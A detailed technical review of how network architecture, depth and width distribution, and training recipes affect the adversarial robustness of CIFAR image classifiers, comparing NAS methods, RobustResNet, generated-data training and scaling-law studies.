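Comparing networks with equal parameter counts controls for size unusually well here. Only the convolutions in a cell have weights, and a 3×3 convolution has about nine times as many as a 1×1 convolution. A cell has only six edges, so it cannot replace one 3×3 convolution with nine 1×1 convolutions. Two networks with equal parameter counts must therefore have the same number of each kind. Their convolutions also need the same amount of computation, because all the edges in a cell work on feature maps of the same size. The networks differ only in where the convolutions are and in which operations the other edges hold.

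However, the 41% figure comes from milder attacks than the usual test uses. After standard training, the best network in the entire space averaged only about 30% under FGSM and PGD at 3/255 and 8/255, so a mean of 41% must include easier attacks. The doubling therefore does not apply to PGD at 8/255, where accuracy after standard training is probably close to zero.

The result also does not show that the same layouts would rank highest after adversarial training. The two PGD rankings barely agree, and Wu and colleagues did not group their networks by parameter count. Their dataset could be used to check this, since it contains the same networks. The 21-point range is good evidence that layout matters under weak attacks after standard training. It is not comparable to the five-point gain claimed for RobNet, which came from adversarially trained networks and a stronger attack.

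### Search algorithms against random sampling

Once every network's accuracy has been measured, a search algorithm can look up a candidate's score without training the network. Wu and colleagues ran three algorithms 100 times each on CIFAR-10 and allowed 150 look-ups per run, about 2% of the distinct networks. Random search picks 150 networks at random and keeps the best. Regularised evolution mutates good networks and discards the oldest. Local search evaluates networks that differ from the current one by a single operation and moves to a better one.

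The first three algorithms score a network by looking up its accuracy under PGD at 8/255. The other methods tested choose a network without looking up its accuracy. KNAS, EigenNAS, NASI and NASWOT score untrained networks, while DARTS and AdvRush train a supernet. This table gives the accuracy of the chosen networks after adversarial training.

| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 at 3/255 | PGD-20 at 8/255 |
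|---|---|---|---|
| Best network by average robust accuracy | 79.4% | 69.2% | 48.2% |
| Local search | 79.4% | 68.9% | 48.1% |
| Regularised evolution | 78.9% | 68.6% | 47.8% |
| Random search | 77.1% | 67.1% | 47.1% |
| KNAS | 76.7% | 67.0% | 47.2% |
| EigenNAS | 76.6% | 66.8% | 47.1% |
| NASWOT | 76.6% | 66.8% | 47.1% |
| NASI | 66.6% | 56.7% | 37.9% |
| AdvRush | 58.7% | 48.9% | 33.0% |
| DARTS | 33.2% | 28.5% | 21.3% |

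Local search beats random search by one point under PGD at 8/255 and by 2.3 points in clean accuracy. Its PGD accuracy is within 0.1 points of the best network's. Random search does well because so many networks are nearly as good as the best. The best of 150 random networks would be expected to rank about 43rd out of 6,466, so the top 40 or so probably lie within little more than one point of each other. Some of their order must also be due to chance, which tends to raise the top network's measured accuracy.

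The choice of score hardly matters either. When Wu and colleagues had the search algorithms score networks by clean accuracy instead of accuracy under PGD, the robust accuracy of the chosen networks fell by 0.3 points with local search, 0.2 with regularised evolution and 0.1 with random search. The scored networks were still adversarially trained, so using clean accuracy saves only the computation for the attack at test time.

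Without such a dataset, 150 look-ups would mean 150 adversarial training runs. At just under two hours each, that is about 280 GPU-hours for these small networks, and it would be far more for a wide residual network. DARTS and AdvRush are designed to avoid this computation, but in NAS-Bench-201 they find less robust networks than random search does. AdvRush's network is 14 points less robust, and DARTS's is 26 points less robust.

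The comparison favours random search, which uses the true scores of 150 trained networks. It would be fairer to compare AdvRush with a typical random network, but the median score is unpublished. Even so, clean accuracies of 59% for AdvRush and 33% for DARTS show that both methods chose poor networks. DARTS did worse without AdvRush's curvature penalty, so the penalty is probably not the cause. A more likely cause is a known weakness of DARTS, which sometimes fills a cell with skip connections and leaves too few convolutions.

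AdvRush still has a small lead over P-DARTS in the DARTS search space, but this failure shows that a method can work in one search space and fail in another.

### What the neural tangent kernel can predict

KNAS trains no candidates, yet it matches the best of 150 trained random networks. Its score comes from the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how a very wide network learns. For two images xᵢ and xⱼ, the kernel is

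$$k(x_i, x_j) = \lim_{m\to\infty} \left\langle \frac{\partial f(x_i, W)}{\partial W},\; \frac{\partial f(x_j, W)}{\partial W} \right\rangle$$

where f is the network's output, W its weights before training and m its width. The kernel measures how much a weight update based on one image changes the output for the other. If two images from different classes have nearly the same gradient, an update that corrects one tends to spoil the other, and the network learns to separate them slowly.

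Wu and colleagues used this kernel to derive an upper bound on a network's error after a mixture of standard and adversarial training. With adversarial training alone, the bound on the expected error under attack is

$$\tilde{O}\left(\sqrt{\frac{L^2\, y^{\top} \hat{K}_{2\rho}^{-1}\, y}{N}}\right) + O\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}}\right)$$

Here L is the number of layers, N the number of training images and y the list of their labels, each +1 or −1. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The matrix K̂₂ᵨ contains the kernel values for every pair of training images after an attacker has altered each image twice, with budget ρ each time. The corresponding matrix for error on clean images uses images altered once. An architecture has a better guarantee if, before any training, its gradients separate the altered images in a way that matches their labels.

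The proof needs several assumptions that real image classifiers do not meet:

- The network must be extremely wide, and the training steps so small that the weights stay close to their starting values.
- There are only two classes, every image has the same overall length as a vector, and the attacker's budget limits the ℓ2 norm.
- Training makes a single pass through the data, and the guarantee applies to weights chosen at random from that pass.
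- The search covers activation functions, skip connections and filter sizes, which is not the same set of choices as in NAS-Bench-201.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this nearly linear kind of learning cannot fully explain how practical networks succeed.

The bound is also a poor guide to the actual error rate. To simplify it, Wu and colleagues replace the matrix expression with a larger one, N/λ, where λ is the matrix's smallest eigenvalue. The N then cancels, and the first term becomes L/√λ, apart from constants and logarithms. More training images reduce this term only if they also raise λ, and the bound is below 100% error only if λ exceeds L². The kernel is therefore more useful for ranking architectures than for predicting their accuracy.

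It has some experimental support as a ranking score. Wu and colleagues computed an approximate version for the networks in NAS-Bench-201 and compared it with the networks' accuracy after adversarial training. Kernels built from attacked images had a clearly higher correlation with accuracy than kernels built from clean images, and FGSM images generally worked better than PGD images. For KNAS, they used PGD images and only 50 samples per network.

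Yet KNAS barely beats the other low-compute scores. NASWOT, which does not use the neural tangent kernel, chose a network only 0.1 points less robust. EigenNAS does use the kernel, and its results match NASWOT's exactly on all five published measures, which suggests that the two methods chose the same network.

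## Redistributing depth and width to use fewer parameters

Every network in NAS-Bench-201 has the same skeleton. The searches behind RobNet, AdvRush and RACL also chose only the operations and connections inside cells, while people decided how many cells to stack and how many channels to give them. Two studies of hand-designed networks varied depth and width instead. Both found networks that were more robust than a standard wide residual network and had about half as many parameters. The savings in computation were much smaller, and some of the more robust networks needed more computation than the networks they outperformed.

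In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) changed only depth and width. Huang, Lu and colleagues, the separate team that retested RobNet, also redesigned the residual block.

### Where a wide residual network keeps its parameters

WRN-34-10 processes an image in three stages, each with five residual blocks of two convolutions. At the start of the second and third stages, the height and width of the feature maps halve and the number of channels doubles. A 3×3 convolution with c input and c output channels has 9c² parameters, and it uses all of them at each of the h × w positions in the feature map:

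$$\text{parameters} = 9c^2, \qquad \text{operations} = 9c^2 \times h w$$

Doubling c multiplies the parameters by four. Because the number of positions falls by a factor of four at the same time, the number of operations stays the same. Adding up the layers gives these totals for WRN-34-10:

| Stage | Feature map | Channels | Parameters (millions) | Operations (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32×32 | 160 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
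| 2 | 16×16 | 320 | 8.8 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 8×8 | 640 | 35.2 | 2.3 |

The last stage has three quarters of the parameters but does only a third of the arithmetic. Moving blocks from the last stage to the first therefore reduces the parameter count but not the amount of arithmetic.

### The 125 depth settings

Huang, Wang and colleagues varied the number of blocks in each stage of WRN-34-10 among 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, which gives 5³ = 125 networks. They trained all of them on CIFAR-10 with the plain adversarial loss and ten PGD steps, and tested them with PGD-20 at the usual budget.

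The most robust of the 125 networks had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three stages (9-7-1). It has 22.19 million parameters, less than half of WRN-34-10's 46 million, and its robust accuracy is about 54%, compared with about 52% for WRN-34-10. The standard 5-5-5 layout ranked 45th. All five of the best networks had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The best result out of 125 is partly due to luck, but changing one stage at a time showed the same pattern. Removing blocks from the first or second stage lowered robust accuracy, and removing them from the last stage raised it.

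Networks with about 20 million parameters differed by about six points in robust accuracy depending on where their blocks were. This comparison controls for parameters but not for computation. The 1-1-3 and 9-7-1 layouts have almost the same number of parameters, but 1-1-3 needs 1.9 billion operations per image and 9-7-1 needs 7.6 billion. Some of the six points could therefore come from the extra layers and arithmetic in the better networks. But more computation alone is not enough. Networks with more than 80 million parameters, all with nine blocks in the last stage, need more than 8 billion operations per image and were still less robust than some of those with 20 million parameters.

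The winning 9-7-1 network also needs about 14% more operations than WRN-34-10. It takes half the storage but would run no faster.

### Narrowing the last stage

Reducing width worked better. Huang, Wang and colleagues kept five blocks in every stage and changed the widening factor, which is 10 throughout WRN-34-10. Lowering it from 10 to 4 in the last stage alone gave a network with only 17.05 million parameters that was about as robust as 9-7-1. This 10-10-4 network also needs less computation, at about 4.8 billion operations, 28% fewer than WRN-34-10.

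The last stage can also become too small. Without it, the network scored two points lower than WRN-34-10. With one block and a widening factor of 2 in that stage, the network was only as robust as WRN-34-10, though it had 70% fewer parameters. Huang, Wang and colleagues tried all 25 combinations of their five best depth settings and five best width settings, and none beat 10-10-4.

They then multiplied all three widths by the same factor:

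| Widening factors | Parameters (millions) | Operations (billions) | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-5-2 | 4.27 | 1.2 | 84.31% | 54.07% |
| 10-10-4 | 17.05 | 4.8 | 87.00% | 54.99% |
| 15-15-6 | 38.33 | 10.8 | 87.68% | 55.33% |
| 20-20-8 | 68.12 | 19.1 | 88.12% | 55.35% |

The smallest network here has less than a tenth of WRN-34-10's parameters, yet its robust accuracy is about two points higher. Increasing the parameter count from 4 million to 68 million adds only 1.3 points.

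The largest, WRN-34-R, has about as many parameters as WRN-34-12. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 was higher than WRN-34-12's by 0.9 points after training with the plain loss, 1.6 with TRADES and 1.3 with MART, a loss that gives more weight to images the network misclassifies. On CIFAR-100 the gains ranged from 0.4 to 1.7 points. These figures use the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from each training run. With the plain loss, using the best checkpoint instead of the last one raised WRN-34-12's accuracy by 3.1 points, over three times the gain from the new widths.

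### The Lipschitz argument

Huang, Wang and colleagues explain these results with the Lipschitz constant, the measure of sensitivity that RACL's search also tries to control. For a plain network whose weights in layer j are independent random numbers with a normal distribution and standard deviation σⱼ, they prove that the expected constant satisfies

$$L \le \prod_{j=1}^{n} \left(\sqrt{h_{j-1}} + \sqrt{h_j}\right)\sigma_j$$

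where hⱼ is the width of layer j. Each factor comes from random matrix theory, which gives √N + √n as an upper limit on the average amount by which an N × n matrix of standard normal numbers can stretch a vector. Multiplying the limits for all the layers gives the bound for the network. A similar formula for convolutions also includes the size of the feature maps.

The bound grows with width, and it grows exponentially with depth as long as each factor is greater than 1. Cutting the width of ten consecutive layers to 40% multiplies each factor by √0.4, or about 0.63, and the whole product by about 0.01. Huang, Wang and colleagues argue that a network needs enough capacity to learn from attacked images but that every extra layer or channel can make it less stable, so the best design removes capacity where the network needs it least.

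However, the formula does not imply that the last stage is the one to narrow. Narrowing ten layers in the first stage would lower the bound by the same factor, but in the experiments it made the network less robust.

The assumption of random weights is another weakness. The bound grows with width only if σ stays the same, but the usual initialisation shrinks σ in proportion to 1/√h as layers widen, which cancels the growth. Training then changes the weights further. Huang, Wang and colleagues plotted the weights of three trained layers to check that their distribution was close to normal, but such a plot cannot show that the weights are independent. Like RACL's bound, the formula is only an upper limit.

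They therefore also measured how far attacks moved the output of trained networks:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{x_i'}\frac{\|f(x_i)-f(x_i')\|_1}{\|x_i-x_i'\|_\infty}$$

Here PGD-20 looks for the altered image x′ that gives the largest ratio of output change to pixel change. Narrowing the last stage lowered this ratio and raised the share of images whose predicted class the attack could not change. Narrowing the first stage made the blocks in that stage more stable, but not the whole network. Narrowing the second stage lowered the ratio for the whole network, but robust accuracy still fell.

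A lower Lipschitz value is therefore not enough to make a network more robust. Huang, Wang and colleagues suspect that the last stage matters most because it is closest to the output, but they have no proof. The experiments support a small last stage better than the theorem does.

### The RobustResNet block

Huang, Lu and colleagues adversarially trained more than 1,200 networks, mostly with TRADES at a robustness weight of 6. They began with the residual block. A wide residual network uses the basic block, which has two 3×3 convolutions. Their replacement differs from it in four ways:

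- A bottleneck block puts one 3×3 convolution between two 1×1 convolutions.
- Aggregated convolution splits the channels into four groups and processes them in parallel.
- Hierarchical convolution splits the channels into eight groups and passes the result for one group on to the next, so that later groups combine information from a wider area of the image.
- Residual squeeze-and-excitation rescales each channel according to its average value.

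Ordinary squeeze-and-excitation multiplies a channel x by a learned number s between 0 and 1, so it can shrink the channel almost to zero. In the large bottleneck network, it lowered accuracy under PGD-20 by 0.6 points. The residual version outputs x + sx, so the original channel passes through even when s is close to 0. This version raised accuracy by 0.3 to 0.5 points.

The researchers added the four changes one after another to a network with the dimensions of WRN-70-16:

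| Block | Parameters (millions) | PGD-20, CIFAR-10 | Change | PGD-20, CIFAR-100 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 267 | 56.78% | | 29.76% | |
| Bottleneck | 265 | 57.49% | +0.71 | 32.08% | +2.32 |
| With aggregated convolution | 265 | 57.50% | +0.01 | 31.63% | −0.45 |
| With hierarchical convolution | 262 | 59.48% | +1.98 | 33.46% | +1.83 |
| With residual squeeze-and-excitation | 270 | 60.48% | +1.00 | 33.88% | +0.42 |

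All five networks need about 39 billion operations, so greater size cannot explain the total gains of 3.7 and 4.1 points. Hierarchical convolution contributes about half of the gain on CIFAR-10. Aggregated convolution adds almost nothing under PGD-20, but 0.5 points under CW-40 on CIFAR-10. Each component's measured gain also depends on the order in which the components were added. Aggregated convolution made the basic block less robust, so its effect depends on the rest of the block.

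Several other changes did not help. Kernels larger than 3×3 brought no general improvement on images of normal size, and no other normalisation method did better overall than batch normalisation. Smooth activation functions, which replace the sharp corner of the usual ReLU with a curve, mostly did no better than ReLU with this training recipe.

### The scaling rule

Huang, Lu and colleagues trained 343 networks with different numbers of blocks in the three stages and 512 with different widening factors to find the best dimensions. Total depth and total width correlated little with robustness, but their distribution across the stages mattered. The researchers averaged the layouts of the top-ranked networks and obtained ratios of 2:2:1 for depth and 2:2.5:1 for width. Like the findings of the 2021 study, these ratios favour a small last stage.

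They next varied the balance between depth and width at a fixed number of operations. If D is the total number of blocks and W is the sum of the three widening factors, depth's share is

$$r_D = \frac{D}{D+W}$$

Robust accuracy rose until r_D reached about 0.7 and then fell quickly. WRN-28-10, with four blocks per stage and a widening factor of 10, has an r_D of only 0.29. The proposed rule is to keep r_D at 0.7, a depth-to-width ratio of 7:3, and enlarge the network until it reaches the desired number of operations. The smallest design, A1, has 14, 14 and 7 blocks in its three stages, with widening factors of 5, 7 and 3. The value 0.7 applies only to this family of networks, because it compares a count of blocks with multiples of a base number of channels.

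Building a network with the A1 dimensions and basic blocks shows the effect of the layout alone. This network has about 19 million parameters, only a quarter of them in the last stage. Huang, Lu and colleagues report that it was more robust than WRN-70-16, which has 14 times the parameters and needs 8 times the operations. WRN-70-16 was 0.9 points more robust than WRN-28-10 under PGD-20 and 1.4 points more robust under CW-40, so the layout must have improved robustness over WRN-28-10 by at least that much, with about the same computation.

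At the largest size, the layout only reduces the number of parameters, and the new block provides the whole gain in accuracy. A WRN-70-16 with the new block and its original dimensions has 60.5% accuracy under PGD-20 with 270 million parameters. RobustResNet-A4, which uses the same block but also follows the scaling rule, has 60.3% with 147 million. Both need about 39 billion operations.

### Parameters saved and computation saved

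Combining the block and the rule gives four networks, A1 to A4, each with about twice the operations of the one before. Each has a wide residual network of similar running cost as its baseline. These are the results after TRADES training, averaged over three runs:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Operations (billions) | Clean | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 | 5.20 | 84.62% | 51.66% | 25.26% |
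| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2 | 5.11 | 85.46% | 54.42% | 26.75% |
| WRN-34-12 | 66.5 | 9.60 | 84.93% | 51.97% | 25.47% |
| WRN-34-R | 68.1 | 19.1 | 85.80% | 53.23% | 26.31% |
| RobustResNet-A2 | 39.0 | 10.8 | 85.80% | 55.49% | 27.68% |
| WRN-46-14 | 128 | 18.6 | 85.22% | 52.63% | 26.28% |
| RobustResNet-A3 | 75.9 | 19.9 | 86.79% | 55.84% | 28.48% |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 | 38.8 | 85.51% | 52.80% | 26.12% |
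| RobustResNet-A4 | 147 | 39.4 | 87.10% | 56.29% | 29.00% |

With 53% to 59% of the parameters, the RobustResNets have higher robust accuracy than their baselines, by 2.8 to 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 to 2.9 points on CIFAR-100. Their clean accuracy is also higher. These results come from one training recipe, but Huang, Lu and colleagues also report gains under several others.

The two networks in each pair need nearly the same amount of computation, however. RobustResNet-A1 has 47% fewer parameters than WRN-28-10 but needs only 2% fewer operations, and A2 to A4 each need slightly more operations than their baselines. Replacing WRN-28-10 with A1 would reduce storage and improve accuracy, but would barely reduce the computation needed for inference or for each step of adversarial training.

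The new networks reduce computation only if the user chooses a smaller one. A1 has 1.6 points higher robust accuracy than WRN-70-16 and uses about an eighth of the operations. A4's robust accuracy is only 1.9 points higher than A1's, and it uses almost eight times as much computation.

Comparing networks by parameter count alone can be misleading. WRN-34-R beats WRN-34-12 by 1.3 points with nearly the same number of parameters, but it needs twice the operations because its design moves channels from the last stage to earlier ones, where the same number of parameters takes more arithmetic. Its lead is only 0.6 points over WRN-46-14, which needs about as much computation, so the gain is smaller when the limit is computing time rather than storage.

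Networks with equal operation counts can still run at different speeds. RobustResNet-A1 has 35 blocks with three convolutions each, and WRN-28-10 has 12 blocks with two. A graphics card has to finish one layer before it starts the next, and hierarchical convolution adds more steps that must run in order. A1 could therefore take longer than WRN-28-10, but Huang, Lu and colleagues don't report running times, only operation counts.

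### What this means for automated search

Huang, Lu and colleagues criticise automated searches for needing a lot of computation, leaving depth and width to human designers, and not explaining why the resulting networks work. They report that, with TRADES training, their RobustResNet-A1 scored 6.9 points higher under AutoAttack than RobNet-large-v2, 3.1 higher than RACL and 1.5 higher than AdvRush. In an appendix, they claim a lead of at least 2.5% over networks found by automated search, but the results for AdvRush do not support this.

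The comparison does not show that people design better networks than search algorithms do. The DARTS search space contains neither hierarchical convolution nor squeeze-and-excitation, so AdvRush and RACL could not have produced networks that use them. Huang, Lu and colleagues also set the depth and width of the enlarged AdvRush and RACL networks themselves, without applying their scaling rule.

The objection about compute is also weak, because training 1,200 networks is itself a search, and one that takes far more compute than AdvRush or ARNAS. The grid's advantage is that it produced a rule other people can use without repeating the search. The rule was developed on CIFAR-10 with TRADES and tested mainly in the same setting, which favours networks built with it over others. Their leads on CIFAR-100 are less open to this criticism.

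Redistributing depth and width can also improve a searched network. Huang, Wang and colleagues narrowed the last stage of a DARTS network, which cut it from 6.58 to 2.53 million parameters and raised its accuracy under PGD-20 from 54.2% to 55.0%. They also report a gain under AutoAttack, but the narrowed network's AutoAttack and CW figures are identical to those of a narrowed DenseNet-121 at both checkpoints, so they are probably a copying error.

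Some of ARNAS's advantage may come from the same change. ARNAS doubles the number of filters only once, so its last stage is narrower relative to the earlier ones than in a normal DARTS network. The 5-5-2 wide residual network has a similar number of parameters and operations to ARNAS, and reaches 54.1% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 55.9% for ARNAS. The training recipes differ, so the 1.8-point gap is only a rough guide, but a simple change in width seems able to achieve much of what ARNAS gained over older designs.

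*Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness* presents a reinforcement learning agent that automates these choices. The agent receives a description of a large network, the dataset, the attack and the computing budget. For each stage, it chooses how much depth and width to keep and whether to use the RobustResNet block. The rationale is that one fixed rule cannot suit every attack and network size. When the target attack was AutoAttack, the agent shrank the last stage most, which agrees with both grid studies. However, it scores each candidate on only 256 images. At 50% accuracy, the sampling error is about three points, as large as many of the differences between designs, so the agent needs many candidates to learn which choices help.

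### What later studies confirm and dispute

Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, looked for design rules that would also work for networks with more than three stages. For each stage except the last, they divide the number of channels by the number of blocks, then average the results. The most robust networks had averages between 7.5 and 13.5. WRN-28-10 has an average of 60 and RobustResNet-A1 about 20, so both rules imply that the usual wide residual network is too wide and shallow, but *Robust Principles* favours a lower ratio. Peng and colleagues tuned their range on ImageNet. *RobArch* (2023) also reports that, on ImageNet, networks with about 25 million parameters differ in robustness when their width is distributed differently. Peng and colleagues adopted the smaller last stage from the earlier studies, so their work does not test it independently.

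Peng and colleagues dispute the need for residual squeeze-and-excitation. The ordinary version has a reduction ratio r, which controls how much it compresses the channel averages before computing the scaling factors. Adding it to WRN-22-10 raised accuracy under AutoAttack by about 0.75 points with r between 2 and 8 and by 0.5 points with r = 16, but lowered it with r = 32 or 64. Peng and colleagues suggest that Huang, Lu and colleagues saw a loss because they tested only r = 16. But Peng and colleagues found a gain at r = 16, so the ratio cannot be the full explanation. The networks, blocks and training losses also differed. The two teams also disagree about smooth activation functions, which Peng and colleagues found helpful on every dataset they tried.

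Peng and colleagues' redesign of WRN-28-10 keeps its 37 million parameters but makes the network deeper and narrower and adds squeeze-and-excitation and a smooth activation function. With the plain adversarial loss, the redesign raised accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 from 48.45% to 51.96%. With TRADES, accuracy rose only from 51.79% to 52.10%. Huang, Lu and colleagues had a similar baseline of 51.66%, so the two experiments are fairly comparable, yet RobustResNet-A1 gained 2.8 points and this redesign gained 0.3. One possible reason is that Peng and colleagues did not use hierarchical convolution, the largest single contributor to the RobustResNet block's gains. They compared their design with WRN-34-R but not with any RobustResNet, so their comparison does not test the RobustResNet results.

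The benefit of width also depends on the weight that TRADES gives to robustness. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) reports PGD results for a 34-layer wide residual network at several weights:

| Robustness weight | Widening factor 5 | Widening factor 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 54.50% | 54.23% |
| 12 | 55.56% | 55.80% |
| 18 | 55.21% | 56.29% |

At a weight of 6, doubling the width does not improve accuracy under PGD, which fits the view that extra parameters are wasted. At a weight of 18, the wider network is 1.1 points more accurate than the narrower one and 2.1 points more accurate than it was at 6. Huang, Lu and colleagues used a weight of 6 for every network in their main comparison. With a higher weight, WRN-28-10 and the larger baselines might have come closer to the RobustResNets, though the RobustResNets might have improved too.

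## Stronger training on a fixed network, and both changes together

Increasing the robustness weight in TRADES raised one wide residual network's accuracy by about two points. Other changes to training have had much larger effects. On CIFAR-10, researchers have raised WRN-28-10's accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.7% to 67.3% without changing its depth or width. RobustResNet-A1 beats this network by 2.8 points when both are trained with basic TRADES, but by only 0.9 points when both are trained with a much stronger recipe.

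### From 51.66% to 62.80% on WRN-28-10

Huang, Lu and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 with TRADES for 100 epochs. They also compared their own networks with two stronger versions of WRN-28-10, one by Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) and one by Gowal and colleagues (2020), which appear here in order of accuracy:

| Training of WRN-28-10 | AutoAttack | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 100 epochs | 51.66% | |
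| Longer training, weight averaging and CutMix | 57.50% | +5.84 |
| 500,000 extra images | 62.80% | +5.30 |

Huang, Lu and colleagues used a version of the longer recipe in which training lasts 400 epochs and the learning rate falls only after two thirds of them. Weight averaging and CutMix help prevent robust overfitting, the loss of accuracy on new images that long training usually causes.

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights, θ̄, and moves it slightly towards the current weights θ after every update:

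$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\,\bar\theta + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

With τ = 0.999, θ̄ mainly reflects the last 1,000 updates, or about ten epochs at this recipe's batch size of 512. Single updates push the weights back and forth, and the average cancels much of that movement. Researchers then test the network with θ̄. In the RobustBench table that Croce and colleagues maintain, WRN-34-R, the network with a narrowed last stage, has a robust accuracy of 62.54% with averaging and 61.56% without.

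CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area. If a piece of a cat picture covers 30% of a frog picture, the label becomes 70% frog and 30% cat. The network rarely sees the same combination twice, which makes the training set harder to memorise.

The extra images come from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. They have no labels, so a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 first assigns each one a class, and adversarial training then uses that class as the correct label. There are 500,000 extra images, ten times as many as in CIFAR-10's training set.

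Gowal and colleagues published their result before Rebuffi and colleagues added CutMix, so the 62.80% network does not include every part of the 57.50% recipe. Results for WRN-70-16 from the same two teams separate the effects better:

| WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-10 only | With extra photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Without CutMix | 57.20% | 65.88% |
| With CutMix | 60.07% | 66.56% |

The photographs alone add 8.7 points, and CutMix alone adds 2.9. Together they add 9.4 points, less than the sum of their separate gains, because both make up for a shortage of training images.

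The training method still matters when the data are the same. Huang, Lu and colleagues list four results for WRN-28-10 trained with the same 500,000 photographs, with robust accuracy ranging from 59.53% to 62.80%.

### Generated images

In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues replaced the extra photographs with images from a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures and can then produce new ones from pure noise. The model learned only from CIFAR-10's training set, according to *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), which reuses the same images. In each epoch, 70% of the training images were generated and the rest were real. For their set of one million images, Wang and colleagues generated five million and kept the 20% that a WRN-28-10 classified most confidently.

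Earlier teams generated training images with an older kind of diffusion model. Croce and colleagues list WRN-28-10 at 60.73% robust accuracy when trained with such images and at 63.38% when trained with 100 million of them. Wang and colleagues used the newer generator and reached 67.31%, 4.5 points more than Gowal and colleagues achieved with 500,000 real photographs. A later change to the loss function raised this to 67.73%.

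Although the generator learned only from the training set, its images probably help by giving the classifier plausible new variations in place of repeated pictures. In 400 epochs on CIFAR-10 alone, a network trains on each of the 50,000 pictures 400 times and can memorise much of what they contain.

Clean accuracy improved too. WRN-28-10 has 84.6% clean accuracy with basic TRADES training, 92.4% with the recipe of Wang and colleagues, and 94.8% with standard training. The recipe is therefore 2.4 points below standard training. Bunzel found larger gaps, 4.8 to 7.8 points, for the CIFAR-10 models he could compare with a standard-trained network of the same architecture, perhaps because his standard-trained networks are more accurate.

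A good generator does not guarantee a result like this. In *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023), a WRN-28-10 trained with TRADES for 400 epochs on 20 million images from the same type of generator reached only 63.03%. If an epoch means 50,000 images and 70% of them are generated, the network was trained on at most 14 million of the 20 million generated images.

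In the same experiment, the plain adversarial loss reached 62.42% under AutoAttack, 0.6 points less than TRADES, and did slightly better than TRADES under PGD-100. When Huang, Lu and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 alone, TRADES led by 3.5 points under PGD-20. The choice of loss therefore seems to matter less when training images are plentiful.

Generated images also help on other datasets, though the size of the gain varies. On CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues raised the robust accuracy of WRN-28-10 to 38.83%. This is 6.8 points above the earlier result they compare it with and 13.6 points above the 25.26% that Huang, Lu and colleagues measured after basic TRADES training. Their best result on SVHN improved by 2.9 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, one million images from a generator trained only on that dataset added 1.8 points.

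### Scaling laws for adversarial training

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues studied how far this approach could go. They trained eight wide residual networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They also varied the quality of the images, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a statistical distance between generated and real images. The FID ranged from 35.5 to 1.65, and lower values are better.

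For one generator, they fitted the loss under attack with

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, the second shrinks as the data grow, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Image quality changes B and E.

The computation for a training run is about C = 7822·N·D operations. For a fixed C, a larger network leaves room for fewer images. The best compromise is where a small percentage increase in N would lower the first term by exactly as much as the matching decrease in D would raise the second:

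$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad N^* \propto C^{\,\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D^* \propto C^{\,\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

With good images, the fitted exponents are 0.48 for network size and 0.52 for data. Someone with 100 times the computation should therefore use a network about 9 times as large and about 11 times as many images. With the poorest generator, a different fitting method gave exponents of 0.73 and 0.27, so extra computation is better used on a larger network than on more bad images.

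Bartoldson and colleagues used these results to calculate that the WRN-70-16 of Wang and colleagues, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. With the same amount of computation, they trained a WRN-82-8 with 79 million parameters on more images. It reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the larger network, and needs less than a third of the operations to classify an image. Their formula also predicts that a network half the optimal size needs only about 10% more training computation to reach the same loss, which is worthwhile if many people will use the network.

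More computation alone won't solve the problem, because the fitted curves level off at about 90% robust accuracy even with perfect generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching this level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics processors.

The researchers suspected that some attacked images no longer show the original class. To test this, three team members and GPT-4, a commercial AI model, tried to classify the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images that the team's best network misclassified before or during the attack. The team counted 727 of these images as invalid because they showed nothing recognisable or seemed to show a different class. Leaving these out would raise the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. If people classified all the remaining test images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.5%,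 close to the predicted limit.

Three participants from the research team are too few for a precise estimate, and 32×32 pictures may be unusually easy to spoil. But the result casts doubt on the assumption that a change of 8/255 always preserves the true class.

### The leading RobustBench entries

In May 2026, the table of models that Croce and colleagues provide with RobustBench had these five entries at the top for CIFAR-10:

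| Network | How researchers trained or changed it | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-94-16 | 500 million generated training samples, plus real images | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| WRN-94-16 with MeanSparse | Altered after training | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| WRN-82-8 | Smaller network, more generated images | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| Redesigned WRN-70-16 | Generated images and a new architecture | 93.27% | 71.07% |
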